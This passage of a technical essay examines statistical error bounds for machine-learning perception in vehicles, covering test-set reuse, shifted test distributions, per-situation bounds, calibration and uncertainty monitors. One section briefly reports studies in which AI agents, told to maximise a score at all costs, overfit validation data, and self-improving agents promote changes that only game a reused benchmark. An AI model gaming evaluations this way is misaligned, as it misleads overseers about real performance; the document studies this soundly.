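Suppose the developers test ten recognisers that are all slightly worse than the limit of 0.2%, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 40% if their results are unrelated, and at most 50% however they are related. A larger test set more reliably rejects recognisers far above the limit, but one just above it still passes 5% of the time, because a larger test allows some misses.

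The correction for several bounds, dividing α by their number k, also works here, and the number of test images required grows slowly with k. In a test without misses, each tenfold increase in k adds 1,150 images, so a thousand candidates need 4,947 images, less than twice the number needed for ten.

Retesting after each repair is more complicated because the next recogniser depends on the last result. If the developers learn only whether each recogniser passed, and stop at the first pass, α/k is still enough for up to k attempts. Every earlier result was a fail, so the results cannot influence what the developers try next, beyond showing that another attempt is needed.

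The correction has to be larger if developers learn more from the test results. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies AI agents that search for better models and learn after each submission only whether it beat the best so far. The first submission always counts as an improvement. If the seventh improvement comes within 50 submissions, the six after the first can fall among the other 49 submissions in C(49, 6) ways, about 14 million. A guarantee has to cover the model that each of these feedback histories would have produced. On 5,000 test examples, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. For the stop-sign target, dividing α by 14 million would raise the minimum from 1,497 images to about 9,700.

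Such a count doesn't help once the developers retrain on the missed images, because a recogniser can pass by memorising them. The developers then need a fresh test set. They also still need the smaller α, because if they keep drawing fresh test sets, a recogniser will eventually pass by luck. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a loop in which developers add training data and retrain until the error bound is low enough. This loop also needs the smaller α. If the developers don't know how many rounds it will take, they can use α/2 for the first test, α/4 for the second, and so on.

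These calculations cover the worst case, and ordinary tuning seems to do much less damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings, then compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, choosing by the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. On MRPC, a smaller task about whether two sentences have the same meaning, the inflation was 1.0 to 1.6 points. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no inflation, almost always because the same version did best on both sets. Choosing by the test set also hardly changed the ranking of the models.

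However, an error that would invalidate a safety bound can leave a ranking unchanged. Even the best CIFAR-10 models got almost 5% of images wrong, so the results are weak evidence about limits near 0.2%. Fregonara and colleagues also caution that random search makes little use of earlier test results, and that more adaptive methods could inflate accuracy more.

AI agents now do some of this searching, and how much they overfit depends on what they can see and on their instructions. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when their agents received only scores and a neutral instruction. When they gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the result on that data was more than 10% better than on data the agents had not seen at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that research agents got worse over long searches when they evaluated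 their own work, and that a fixed, hidden evaluation set removed the decline.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examined agents that modify themselves and reuse a benchmark to decide which changes to keep. Choosing the change that scored best on a reused set of 2,000 examples led to 75 false promotions, meaning changes that brought no real improvement. These were nearly 20% of all accepted changes. With 10,000 examples, there were still 71 false promotions.

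Reusing a test set is riskier when the feedback is detailed. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that on a leaderboard with one score, only a new record reveals anything about the test set. With several scores, many more submissions can be the best in some respect, and each of them reveals a little. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combining the rules according to the feedback. At the 90th percentile, scores on the reused data differed from those on held-out data by an average of 8.4 percentage points with feedback on each task and 4.1 with only the overall score. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect. But a developer who reads a separate miss rate for every kind of weather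 after each test is receiving this richer feedback.

Ordinary reuse of a test set may do little harm, but nobody can tell from the reused score whether it has done any, so a safety argument should include the correction. For a moderate number of candidates, the correction requires a few thousand more images.

### Test images that differ from those in use

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's error as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong. A test set instead measures how often those inputs appear in the test. Too many easy images in the test set make the bound too low, and too many hard ones make it too high.

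Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a recogniser that identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. A customer in Germany wants 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and accepts it. Another who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86% and rejects it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is

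4/7 · 95% + 3/7 · 85% ≈ 90.7%.

Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the two results by how common the animals are. In general, each test image receives the weight

(frequency of its condition in use) / (frequency of its condition in the test set).

Conditions on a railway or road combine weather, light, track or road layout, signals and other factors, and there are too many combinations to assign each a probability by hand. Wiesbrock proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*, a structured description of everything that can occur in the application scope, with probabilities. Developers specify how common each property is, such as strong wind, and how properties depend on each other, such as temperature on the season. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, which developers can use to draw a new test set or reweight the results of an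 old one.

Reweighting corrects the average but can widen the bound considerably, which is why Wiesbrock says that the significance levels have to be recalculated. Suppose the stop-sign recogniser misses nothing in 1,497 test images, 15 of which show fog at dusk, but fog at dusk makes up 5% of the images in use instead of 1%. At 95% confidence, no misses in 15 images is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18% in fog at dusk. That would add 5% × 18% = 0.9% to the overall miss rate, so the bound rises from 0.2% to 0.9%. With 75 images of fog at dusk, it would have stayed at about 0.2%.

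If the test set contains no fog, reweighting fails because the formula would divide by zero. The recogniser might miss every sign in the fog, so the bound has to include the full 5%. Wiesbrock therefore requires test data for every combination that occurs with more than negligible probability. For a limit of 0.2%, all the untested conditions together must make up less than 0.2% of the images in use. A condition that the developers never thought of is a worse problem, because they cannot add a modelled frequency for it to the bound.

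The method also assumes that the test images for a condition are typical of it. If all the fog images show light fog, giving them more weight does not show how well the recogniser works in dense fog. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but he admits that this is hardly possible systematically. He argues that a rough model is still better than none. That is reasonable for estimating accuracy, but a safety bound must also allow for how rough the model is.

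Simulated images can supply conditions that are rare or dangerous to photograph, such as snow or an imminent crash. But Bensalem and colleagues warn that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily like a real one, and they want a rigorous argument that the difference doesn't matter. The recogniser may be more or less accurate in simulated fog than in real fog, so developers don't know beforehand whether simulation overstates or understates its accuracy. They can compare its results on real and simulated versions of the same scenes, but the number of real scenes limits how precisely they can estimate the difference. Adding artificial fog to existing photographs also creates dependence, so 30 altered copies of one photograph don't count as 30 independent samples.

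Kaindl and Kramer also warn that their retraining loop may break the usual assumption that training and test data have the same distribution, because it adds unusual cases to the training data. This matters for error bounds calculated from the training data. A bound from a separate test set is valid however the developers trained the model, as long as they don't add the unusual cases to the test set too.

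Kaur states that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless some assumption connects the test inputs to the inputs in use. Without one, all the failures could lie in a region that is rare in the test and common in use. One sufficient assumption is that no set of inputs differs in probability by more than δ between test and use. The failure rate in use is then at most the test-set bound plus δ. For a limit of 0.2%, δ would have to be below 0.2%, and nobody knows how to establish that for camera images.

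A distribution is difficult to match even on purpose. Fregonara and colleagues cite 2018 and 2019 studies that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because of overfitting. These figures compare one test set with another, so they are only an indirect guide to the drop between a test and the road. But if carefully recreating a test set can change accuracy by ten points, a claim that a test set matches German streets to within 0.2 points needs very strong evidence.

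Collecting more images in the same way makes this problem worse. The recogniser in the earlier example misses 10% of signs in fog at dusk and 0.15% overall. Suppose none of the test images show this fog. With 1,497 test images, the 95% bound is at least 0.2%, so it happens to be correct. With a million, the recogniser misses about 500 signs and the bound is about 0.054%, which is too low by almost a factor of three. The larger test gives a very precise measurement of the miss rate outside the fog, but the bound needs to cover the overall miss rate.

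### Drift after release

A test set can match the conditions of use at release and stop matching them later. Weather varies from year to year, cities change their signs, and a manufacturer may fit a new camera. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, treat "no distribution shift" as a testable assumption whose failure voids the guarantee. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems, and found that the assumptions were rarely precise and that those about sensing and perception were often vague.

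Drift in the inputs is easier to detect than a rise in the miss rate. If fog at dusk goes from 1% to 5% of images, a sample of 1,000 stop-sign images will contain about 50 taken in those conditions instead of 10. In the same sample, misses will rise only from about 1.5 to 5.5, and someone has to label the images to find them. But this method detects only changes in conditions that the developers chose to count.

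If the frequencies of known conditions have changed, the developers can reweight the old results, but a new sign or camera requires new test images. The developers can also state in advance how much conditions can drift before the claim no longer holds. For the recogniser in the example, the limit of 0.2% holds as long as no more than 1.5% of the images show fog at dusk and the miss rates for those images and for the rest stay the same.

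## Is a low average error enough when some situations are much worse?

Suppose that 95% of the stop signs in a recogniser's scope appear in clear weather, where it misses 0.1% of them, and the other 5% appear in fog, where it misses 2.1%. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.021 = 0.002,

which just meets a limit of 0.2%. In fog the miss rate is more than ten times that limit, and slightly more than half of all misses happen there. If the share of fog doubles, the overall rate rises to 0.3%. A representative test set measures the average correctly in either case, but the developers still have to decide whether the average is the right quantity to limit.

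### The case for accepting on the average

The Clopper-Pearson bound on the average error is exact, meaning that its confidence level is guaranteed for a test set of any size. It treats the recogniser as a black box, so a supplier can keep the network secret. An auditor can recompute the bound from the number of errors and the number of test cases, and nobody has to define a boundary between conditions such as mist and fog. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that several researchers have found such estimates from held-out data surprisingly hard to beat.

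The bound also limits the expected number of failures. If a fleet meets a million stop signs and the miss rate is at most 0.2%, the expected number of misses is at most 2,000. This is true even if the misses cluster, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. To turn this into a limit on harm, the developers must assume that the mix of situations stays the same and that every miss is equally harmful.

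Under these premises, setting a separate limit for each situation can lead to choosing the worse recogniser. A recogniser that misses 0.19% of signs in both clear weather and fog would meet a limit of 0.2% in each. Another that misses 0.02% in clear weather and 1% in fog would exceed the limit in fog, although its overall miss rate is 0.069%, about a third of the first one's.

Safety engineers already reason this way about rare hazards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* sets a limit on total risk and gives each scenario a share of it. One scenario, a partly blocked lane, occurs about once in 50 hours of operation. Without any safety measure it would cause 2 × 10⁻³ accidents per hour, and its share of the limit is 10⁻⁹. The system may therefore fail in at most

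10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or one in two million. Another scenario is a tree that falls in front of the car in a motorway traffic jam. This happens about 6 times in a billion hours, so the framework accepts the risk and sets no requirement. The car may fail every time.

### Which premises fail

The first premise fails when the mix changes with the season or the place. In a foggy valley where 20% of the signs appear in fog, the miss rate would be 0.5%. No change in the mix can push the rate above 2.1%, the miss rate in fog, but the developers need to measure that rate separately to know this limit.

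Harm can also be concentrated where the errors are, contrary to the second premise. Suppose a miss in fog is three times as likely to cause a crash, because other drivers also see the car late. The recogniser then does as much harm as one that misses 0.41% of signs in clear weather only. Failures can also be rarer where they are more harmful. *When and How Severely* (2026) added noise to the camera images of driving models. It took more noise to make the models' planned paths too inaccurate at stop signals than in lane keeping. But 11.8% of the failures at stop signals were highly severe, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping.

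Poor visibility can disable both the recogniser and the safeguard meant to warn of its failures. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is concerned that Tesla's driver-assistance system did not detect when glare or dust impaired its cameras, or warned drivers only immediately before a crash. A driver who gets no warning has little chance to correct a mistake, so a failure in glare is more dangerous than the same failure in clear conditions. The regulator chose the nine crashes because they might involve poor visibility, so they don't show how much more often the system fails in such conditions.

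Clustering in time doesn't change the expected number of misses, but it concentrates them in a few hours. A car that passes ten stop signs has about a 1% chance of missing at least one in clear weather and a 19% chance in fog, if the misses within each kind of weather are independent. A thousand such cars would miss about 210 signs on a foggy morning and 10 on a clear one. A small team of remote operators helping cars in difficulty may cope with 10 calls but not with 210. This objection, too, implies that misses are not all equally harmful, because the harm from one depends on how many others happen at the same time.

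Finally, some people face the bad situation every day. A pedestrian who crosses in front of such a car in fog 250 times a year can expect about five misses a year, while the average rate would suggest one every two years. Both premises may still hold, so the total may be acceptable. The objection here is to a third premise, usually unstated, that only the total matters and not who bears it. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups can be unhappy with calling its error probability 5%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

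Waymo's robotaxis have a good average safety record but a problem in one situation. Waymo reports that over 270 million miles, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been. But Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The company replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Austin and Atlanta nevertheless asked it to stop offering rides when children travel to and from school, which would remove the situation from the application scope.

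According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the school bus violations happened after the company said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The cars often slowed or stopped before passing the bus, so the fault may lie in the driving decision rather than in recognizing the bus. Illegally passing a bus doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits someone, so the average crash rate could stay excellent even if the cars often passed school buses illegally.

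Defenders of the average can answer the first two objections by recalculating it for a new mix of situations and weighting each miss by its expected harm. Both corrections require the miss rate in each situation, so even someone who cares only about total harm has to measure the situations separately.

### A detector measured by situation

CUBICS is a method for keeping such separate records. Herd and colleagues divide the application scope into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain at night. For each situation, they record how often a component succeeded and failed, and how often the situation occurs.

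They use *subjective logic*, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence supports them. After r successes and s failures, the belief that the component works is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the remaining 2/(r + s + 2) is uncertainty. The estimated success probability is the belief plus half of the uncertainty, or

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is also the average of the Beta distribution that results from a uniform prior.

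Herd and colleagues applied the method to the object detector that found only 5 of 22 people in fog, a neural network called YOLOv12. They trained it on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day, and tested it on 10,000 images reserved for validation. For each person in these images, they counted whether the detector found or missed them. The estimated share it finds is its *recall*:

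| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure is close to the one for clear days. Finding all 22 people in the fog would have raised the overall figure by only 0.07 percentage points.

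The evidence already points to a real weakness in the fog at dawn or dusk, although Herd and colleagues count it among the situations that need more testing because the evidence is thin. If the 22 outcomes are independent, a Clopper-Pearson bound puts the recall there below about 42% with 95% confidence, well under the overall 65%. A detector with 65% recall everywhere would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 samples, so the low recall is unlikely to be a chance result picked out from many situations. The main doubt is whether the outcomes are independent, since several of the 22 people may appear in the same image.

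CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. The estimated recall is again 0.653, but the uncertainty is about 21 times higher than when all the people are counted together. By the formula above, a sample of about 1,150 people, rather than 24,650, would give this much uncertainty. The uncertainty is higher because there is little evidence for rare situations and because it is unclear exactly how common each situation is.

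The records can keep growing after release, for example by running the detector in *shadow mode*, in which the car records its outputs but doesn't act on them. Each output then needs an independent check of whether it was correct. The situation may also be uncertain, so CUBICS divides each outcome among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability is 80% for clear weather and 20% for fog, a miss adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog.

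This rule ignores what the miss itself reveals about the weather. With the stop-sign recogniser's miss rates of 0.1% and 2.1%, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the miss happened in fog as

(0.2 × 0.021) / (0.2 × 0.021 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 0.84.

The rule therefore assigns most of the miss to the wrong situation. Over many outcomes, it underestimates the danger of fog and overestimates the danger of clear weather.

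Herd and colleagues tested the updating in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 outcomes. The estimates approached the true failure rates, and those for rare situations stayed suitably uncertain. But the simulated system's situation was always known, so each outcome counted fully towards one situation, and the simulation did not test the rule for dividing an outcome between situations.

In another experiment, Herd and colleagues examined misjudged conditions by moving up to half of the results from clear days into the records for snow at night, which had plenty of data, and for fog at dawn, which did not. The estimates for both became too optimistic. The effect was moderate for snow, but even small transfers visibly changed the estimate for fog.

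They conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and don't lead to overconfident claims, but their own formulas suggest otherwise for fog. If only 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 people, end up in the fog record, the estimated recall doubles from 0.25 to 0.51 and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The record then overstates both how well the detector works in fog and how much evidence supports that estimate. A rare situation needs especially reliable labels because a few errors can outnumber the real cases.

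With very little data, the estimate depends largely on the prior. The test images included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimated recall is still 0.33, entirely because of the prior, and the uncertainty is 0.67. Anyone using CUBICS for a safety limit should therefore use a cautious bound rather than the estimate.

Herd and colleagues list other limits. Old results count as much as new ones, so the record responds slowly if the detector's performance drifts. The method treats a missed pedestrian near the car the same as one far away. Failures may also cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. The method also leaves out conditions that nobody has defined as a situation.

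### The price of a bound for each situation

For one bound of 0.2% at 95% confidence, the stop-sign developers need 1,497 images without a miss. If they want such a bound in each of 20 situations, and all 20 bounds to be correct with 95% confidence, they can divide the permitted 5% error by 20. Each situation then needs

ln(0.05/20) / ln(0.998) ≈ 2,993 images

without a miss, or 59,860 in total.

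Half of these images are needed only for the joint confidence, which the developers don't always need. If they release the recogniser only when all 20 situations pass, 1,497 images for each are enough, or 29,940 in total. Any situation that exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the recogniser as a whole does too. The developers need the larger number if they want to release the recogniser for whichever situations pass. With only 1,497 images each, if all 20 situations were just above the limit, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

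Collecting the images can be harder than these totals suggest. Suppose stop signs appear in fog at dawn or dusk as rarely as people do in the BDD100K test images. The developers would then have to collect about 3.4 million stop sign images in ordinary driving to get 2,993 in those conditions. They would do better to send cars out when fog is forecast and weight the results afterwards.

The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, for which the same calculation requires about 5.1 million images. Even a good recogniser will almost certainly fail such a test if no misses are allowed. If its true miss rate is 0.02% in each of the 20 situations, a tenth of the limit, it has about a 1 in 160,000 chance of classifying all 59,860 images without a miss. To pass half the time, it would need a miss rate about 170 times lower than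 the limit.

A looser limit for single situations needs far fewer images. With the same joint confidence, a limit of 2% in each of the 20 situations takes 297 images per situation, or 5,940 in total. Combined with a limit of 0.2% on the average, it would cap the harm to people who often meet the worst situation. It would also still reject the recogniser in the opening example, which misses 2.1% in fog.

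Dividing the permitted error equally also makes the margins wider than necessary when situations overlap, as "fog" and "dusk" do. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the joint margin from the data instead. They resample the held-out data many times with replacement and, each time, find the largest deviation in any group after scaling the deviations for group size. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations determines the margin for all groups. In a simulated example, the predictions were supposed to be right 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input and could state with 95% confidence that the predictions were right at least 80.2% of the time in every range of length 1.

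Cherian and Candès's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and the bounds for small groups are loose. Like the resampling of whole videos, their method also can't establish a bound from a test without misses. It is better suited to finding situations where a model is clearly weak. For that purpose, they limit the expected share of flags that are false alarms, because wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly certifying it.

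Dividing a scope into many situations can even weaken the safety requirements. If engineers split fog into a hundred kinds, each may seem rare enough to ignore, like the falling tree. Groß and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, forbids listing situations in so much detail that this inappropriately lowers the required level of safety.

### Why there is no useful guarantee for every input

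If the developers keep dividing situations into narrower ones, each will eventually contain a single input. Mathematicians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions, although such a guarantee would remove all the objections to relying on average error.

The theorems concern methods that output a set of possible answers instead of one. For a stop-sign recogniser, the set could be "sign", "no sign" or both. A set with both always contains the right answer but is useless. Such methods can guarantee that the set contains the right answer for 95% of images on average, assuming only that the images are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Statisticians call this guarantee *distribution-free*.

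Vovk proved that if the 95% guarantee held for every single image, each possible answer would have to be in the set at least 95% of the time, for almost every image that has zero probability of occurring again. With two possible answers, the set would contain at least 1.9 on average. If the output is a number, such as a grip estimate, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows that the guaranteed range would be infinitely wide.

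The reason is that no finite test set covers the immediate surroundings of every image. Suppose two worlds differ only in a tiny region around one new image. In the first, no image in the region contains a stop sign, and in the second, all of them do. If the region has a probability of 10⁻⁸, a test set of a million images has at most a 1% chance of including any image from it. In the remaining cases, the test data are identical in both worlds, so the method has to output the same set in both. To be right in both, that set must contain both answers. More data doesn't help, because for a test set of any size, there is a region so small that the test set will probably miss it.

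Inputs that recur are an exception. If a machine receives only 20 different commands, its developers can test each one thousands of times. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies the range between such cases and inputs that never repeat. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that a test set will hardly ever contain the exact image that the car's camera records next.

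Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a similar result for probabilities, which is closer to what a runtime monitor has to estimate. Suppose a monitor measures brightness and rain so finely that the same readings never recur. Each combination of readings has its own miss probability, and the monitor has to give a range for it. Barber requires the range to be correct only on average over all readings, with confidence 1 − α. If the miss probability happens to be the same value t everywhere, the average width of the range is still at least

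t / (2α) if t ≤ α < 0.5, and 1 − α / (2t) if α < t.

For t = 0.2%, the minimum width is 2 percentage points at 95% confidence and 97.5 percentage points at 99.99%. An upper bound on the miss probability is a range that starts at zero, so these minimum widths apply to it too. They don't shrink with more data, whereas a test-set bound on the average would approach 0.2%.

Each combination of readings appears in the monitor's data at most once, so the data can't show whether every combination has a 0.2% chance of a miss or whether 0.2% of combinations always lead to a miss and the rest never do. In the second case, the correct probability for each combination is either 0 or 1, so a method that works in both cases has to give ranges that often reach 0 or 1.

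Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A method meets this trivially if its average error rate is at most αδ, because a group that large with an error rate above α would by itself push the average above αδ. They proved that when the prediction is a range of numbers, no method can do essentially better, whatever the distribution, as long as inputs never repeat.

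The trivial way also works for a test-set bound, but it takes many images. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.2% in every group that makes up at least 5% of the signs, the developers have to show that the average miss rate is at most 0.01%. This takes 29,956 representative images without a miss, almost the same number as testing 20 situations with 1,497 images each. It also covers situations that nobody thought to define, as long as they make up at least 5% of the signs. For a situation that makes up a thousandth of the signs, the same guarantee would take about 1.5 million images.

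Developers can get better guarantees by fixing a limited collection of groups in advance. Vovk's method guarantees an error rate within each category, and Lei and Wasserman's does the same within each cell of a grid of inputs. This works because each cell has a positive probability, so new inputs keep falling into it and developers can count the errors on them.

Barber and colleagues also examined how rich the collection of groups can be, as measured by its *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of values that describe an input, so it is 1,000,001 for images with a million pixel values. With 100,000 images to learn from, that is far above the level at which Barber and colleagues proved that nothing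 beats the trivial way. If ten measurements describe the input, the VC dimension is only 11, and useful guarantees become possible with enough data. A monitor therefore has a better chance with a few measurements, such as brightness and rain, than with the raw image.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another way to weaken the guarantee, which is to require the error rate to be right on average after weighting the inputs with a chosen function. If the function is 1 in fog and 0 elsewhere, the guarantee applies to fog. If it gives fog twice its usual weight relative to other conditions, the guarantee applies to a season with more fog. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the mathematics of such weaker guarantees as less satisfying, but the guarantees themselves as very promising in practice.

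Developers can also assume that similar inputs have similar error probabilities. Lei and Wasserman show that under such smoothness conditions, their method approaches the desired guarantee for every input as the amount of data grows. The assumption rules out the tiny exceptional regions that the impossibility proofs depend on. It is plausible for a gradual change such as thickening fog, but harder to defend for image pixels, because a small change to them can alter a neural network's output.

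## How can a monitor estimate the error probability of the current output?

A monitor can estimate error probabilities only for groups of images, so it has to sort images into groups. It can sort them by numbers the model produces, such as a confidence score, or by conditions outside the model, such as rain and blur. Either way, the developers first have to count errors on labelled data to estimate each group's error probability.

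### The model's own confidence

A neural network that classifies traffic signs computes a number z for each kind of sign. A function called *softmax* turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to one. The score of class k is

exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all classes j.

The network outputs the class with the highest score, and that score is its *confidence*. The simplest monitor reports one minus the confidence as the uncertainty.

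Confidence is often useful for ranking outputs by how likely they are to be correct. Training raises the score of the right class on each training image, and the scores tend to be closer together on a blurred or unusual image. But Delseny and colleagues warned that a confidence of 99% does not necessarily correspond to an error rate of 1%. If there are two classes and their z values differ by 2, the confidence is 88%. Doubling every z raises the confidence to 98% without changing how the network classifies any image.

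Researchers also compare several answers to the same image. With *dropout*, the monitor runs the network many times, switching off a random part of it each time. An *ensemble* consists of several networks, often five, trained from different random starting points. Both methods use the average score as the confidence and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) object in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* that ensembles need a lot of computation to run and offer no statistical guarantee. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

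Sometimes an uncertainty estimate cannot even rank outputs by their error. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured how well the spread of an ensemble's answers ranked its errors, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The ensemble scored 0.83 under a strong shift in the data but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild shifts, probably because its five networks had learned almost the same function and so rarely disagreed. Dropout scored between 0.21 and 0.45 on the same data.

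### What calibration repairs

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is the *expected calibration error*. Developers sort N outputs into bins by confidence and compute

Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|, summed over all bins,

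where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b.

*Temperature scaling*, a common repair, divides every z by the same number T, which developers choose so that the scores fit a calibration set. A T above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident network. The network still outputs the same classes, and if there are only two classes, the ranking of images by confidence also stays the same. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that such rescaling cannot separate right outputs from wrong ones if the original scores do not differ between them.

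Recalibration also depends on the images in the calibration set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial photographs. On clean images, the networks were right 84% of the time on average, with a calibration error below 0.04 in each main group of networks. When artificial cloud was added at the middle of five levels, average accuracy fell to 34% and almost every network became overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images had almost no effect. For networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images, the calibration error under this cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

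Other methods did little better in these tests. Ensembles helped somewhat at the middle cloud level, but for one network they increased the calibration error at the highest. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, which model a distribution of possible functions, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, to about 0.108. The ranking of outputs by confidence also deteriorated as the cloud thickened. Discarding the least confident 10% of outputs raised accuracy on clean images, but this gain shrank towards zero under thicker cloud. At the highest level, cloud covers the whole image, so there may be nothing left to recognise, but a monitor should report when this happens.

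Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied real changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location, rather than simulated ones such as artificial cloud. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Ensembles improved calibration both on familiar data and after a change. For single models, the best remedy for poor calibration after a change was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, but this often made calibration worse on familiar data.

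Even the best-calibrated method in a comparison can be poorly calibrated. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the best-calibrated method, an ensemble, still had a calibration error of 0.206 on the most strongly corrupted small photographs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that calibrating a trained model helps under mild corruption but can be worse than no calibration under severe shifts. Even on clean images, the errors are too large for a safety limit. Lehmann and colleagues' average gap of more than 3 percentage points is over 15 times the 0.2% that the stop-sign example allows.

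Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be misleading for particular kinds of input, because calibration concerns only averages. Suppose that 1% of the outputs with 99% confidence are wrong, as calibration requires. The error rate could still be 0.5% in clear weather, which accounts for 90% of these outputs, and 5.5% in fog, which accounts for the rest. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes this situation, in which the same confidence corresponds to different error rates for different kinds of input.

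Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, measure the problem with the *grouping loss*, the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score. Here it is

0.9 × (0.005 − 0.01)² + 0.1 × (0.055 − 0.01)² = 0.000225,

which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. No threshold on the confidence can remove this variation, since any rule that looks only at the score has to treat the clear image and the foggy one alike.

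Developers can still get a guarantee from confidence scores by dividing the scores into fixed bins and using held-out images to compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on each bin's error probability. The guarantee comes from counting the errors in each bin, so it would be just as valid if they had sorted the images in some other way.

### Building an uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper sorts inputs by conditions that an engineer can name. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) describes a wrapper that is added to an existing model and treats that model as a black box.

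The first step is to choose *quality factors*, measurable conditions that may make an output wrong. For a camera, these include rain, darkness, blur and dirt on the lens. The car can measure rain with a rain sensor or with a second network that recognises rain in the image. Kläs argues for keeping this measurement separate from the recogniser because the information needed to judge an output is not necessarily the information needed to produce it. For example, a rain sensor can't identify the sign ahead, but its reading may help a lot in predicting whether the recogniser will get the sign wrong.

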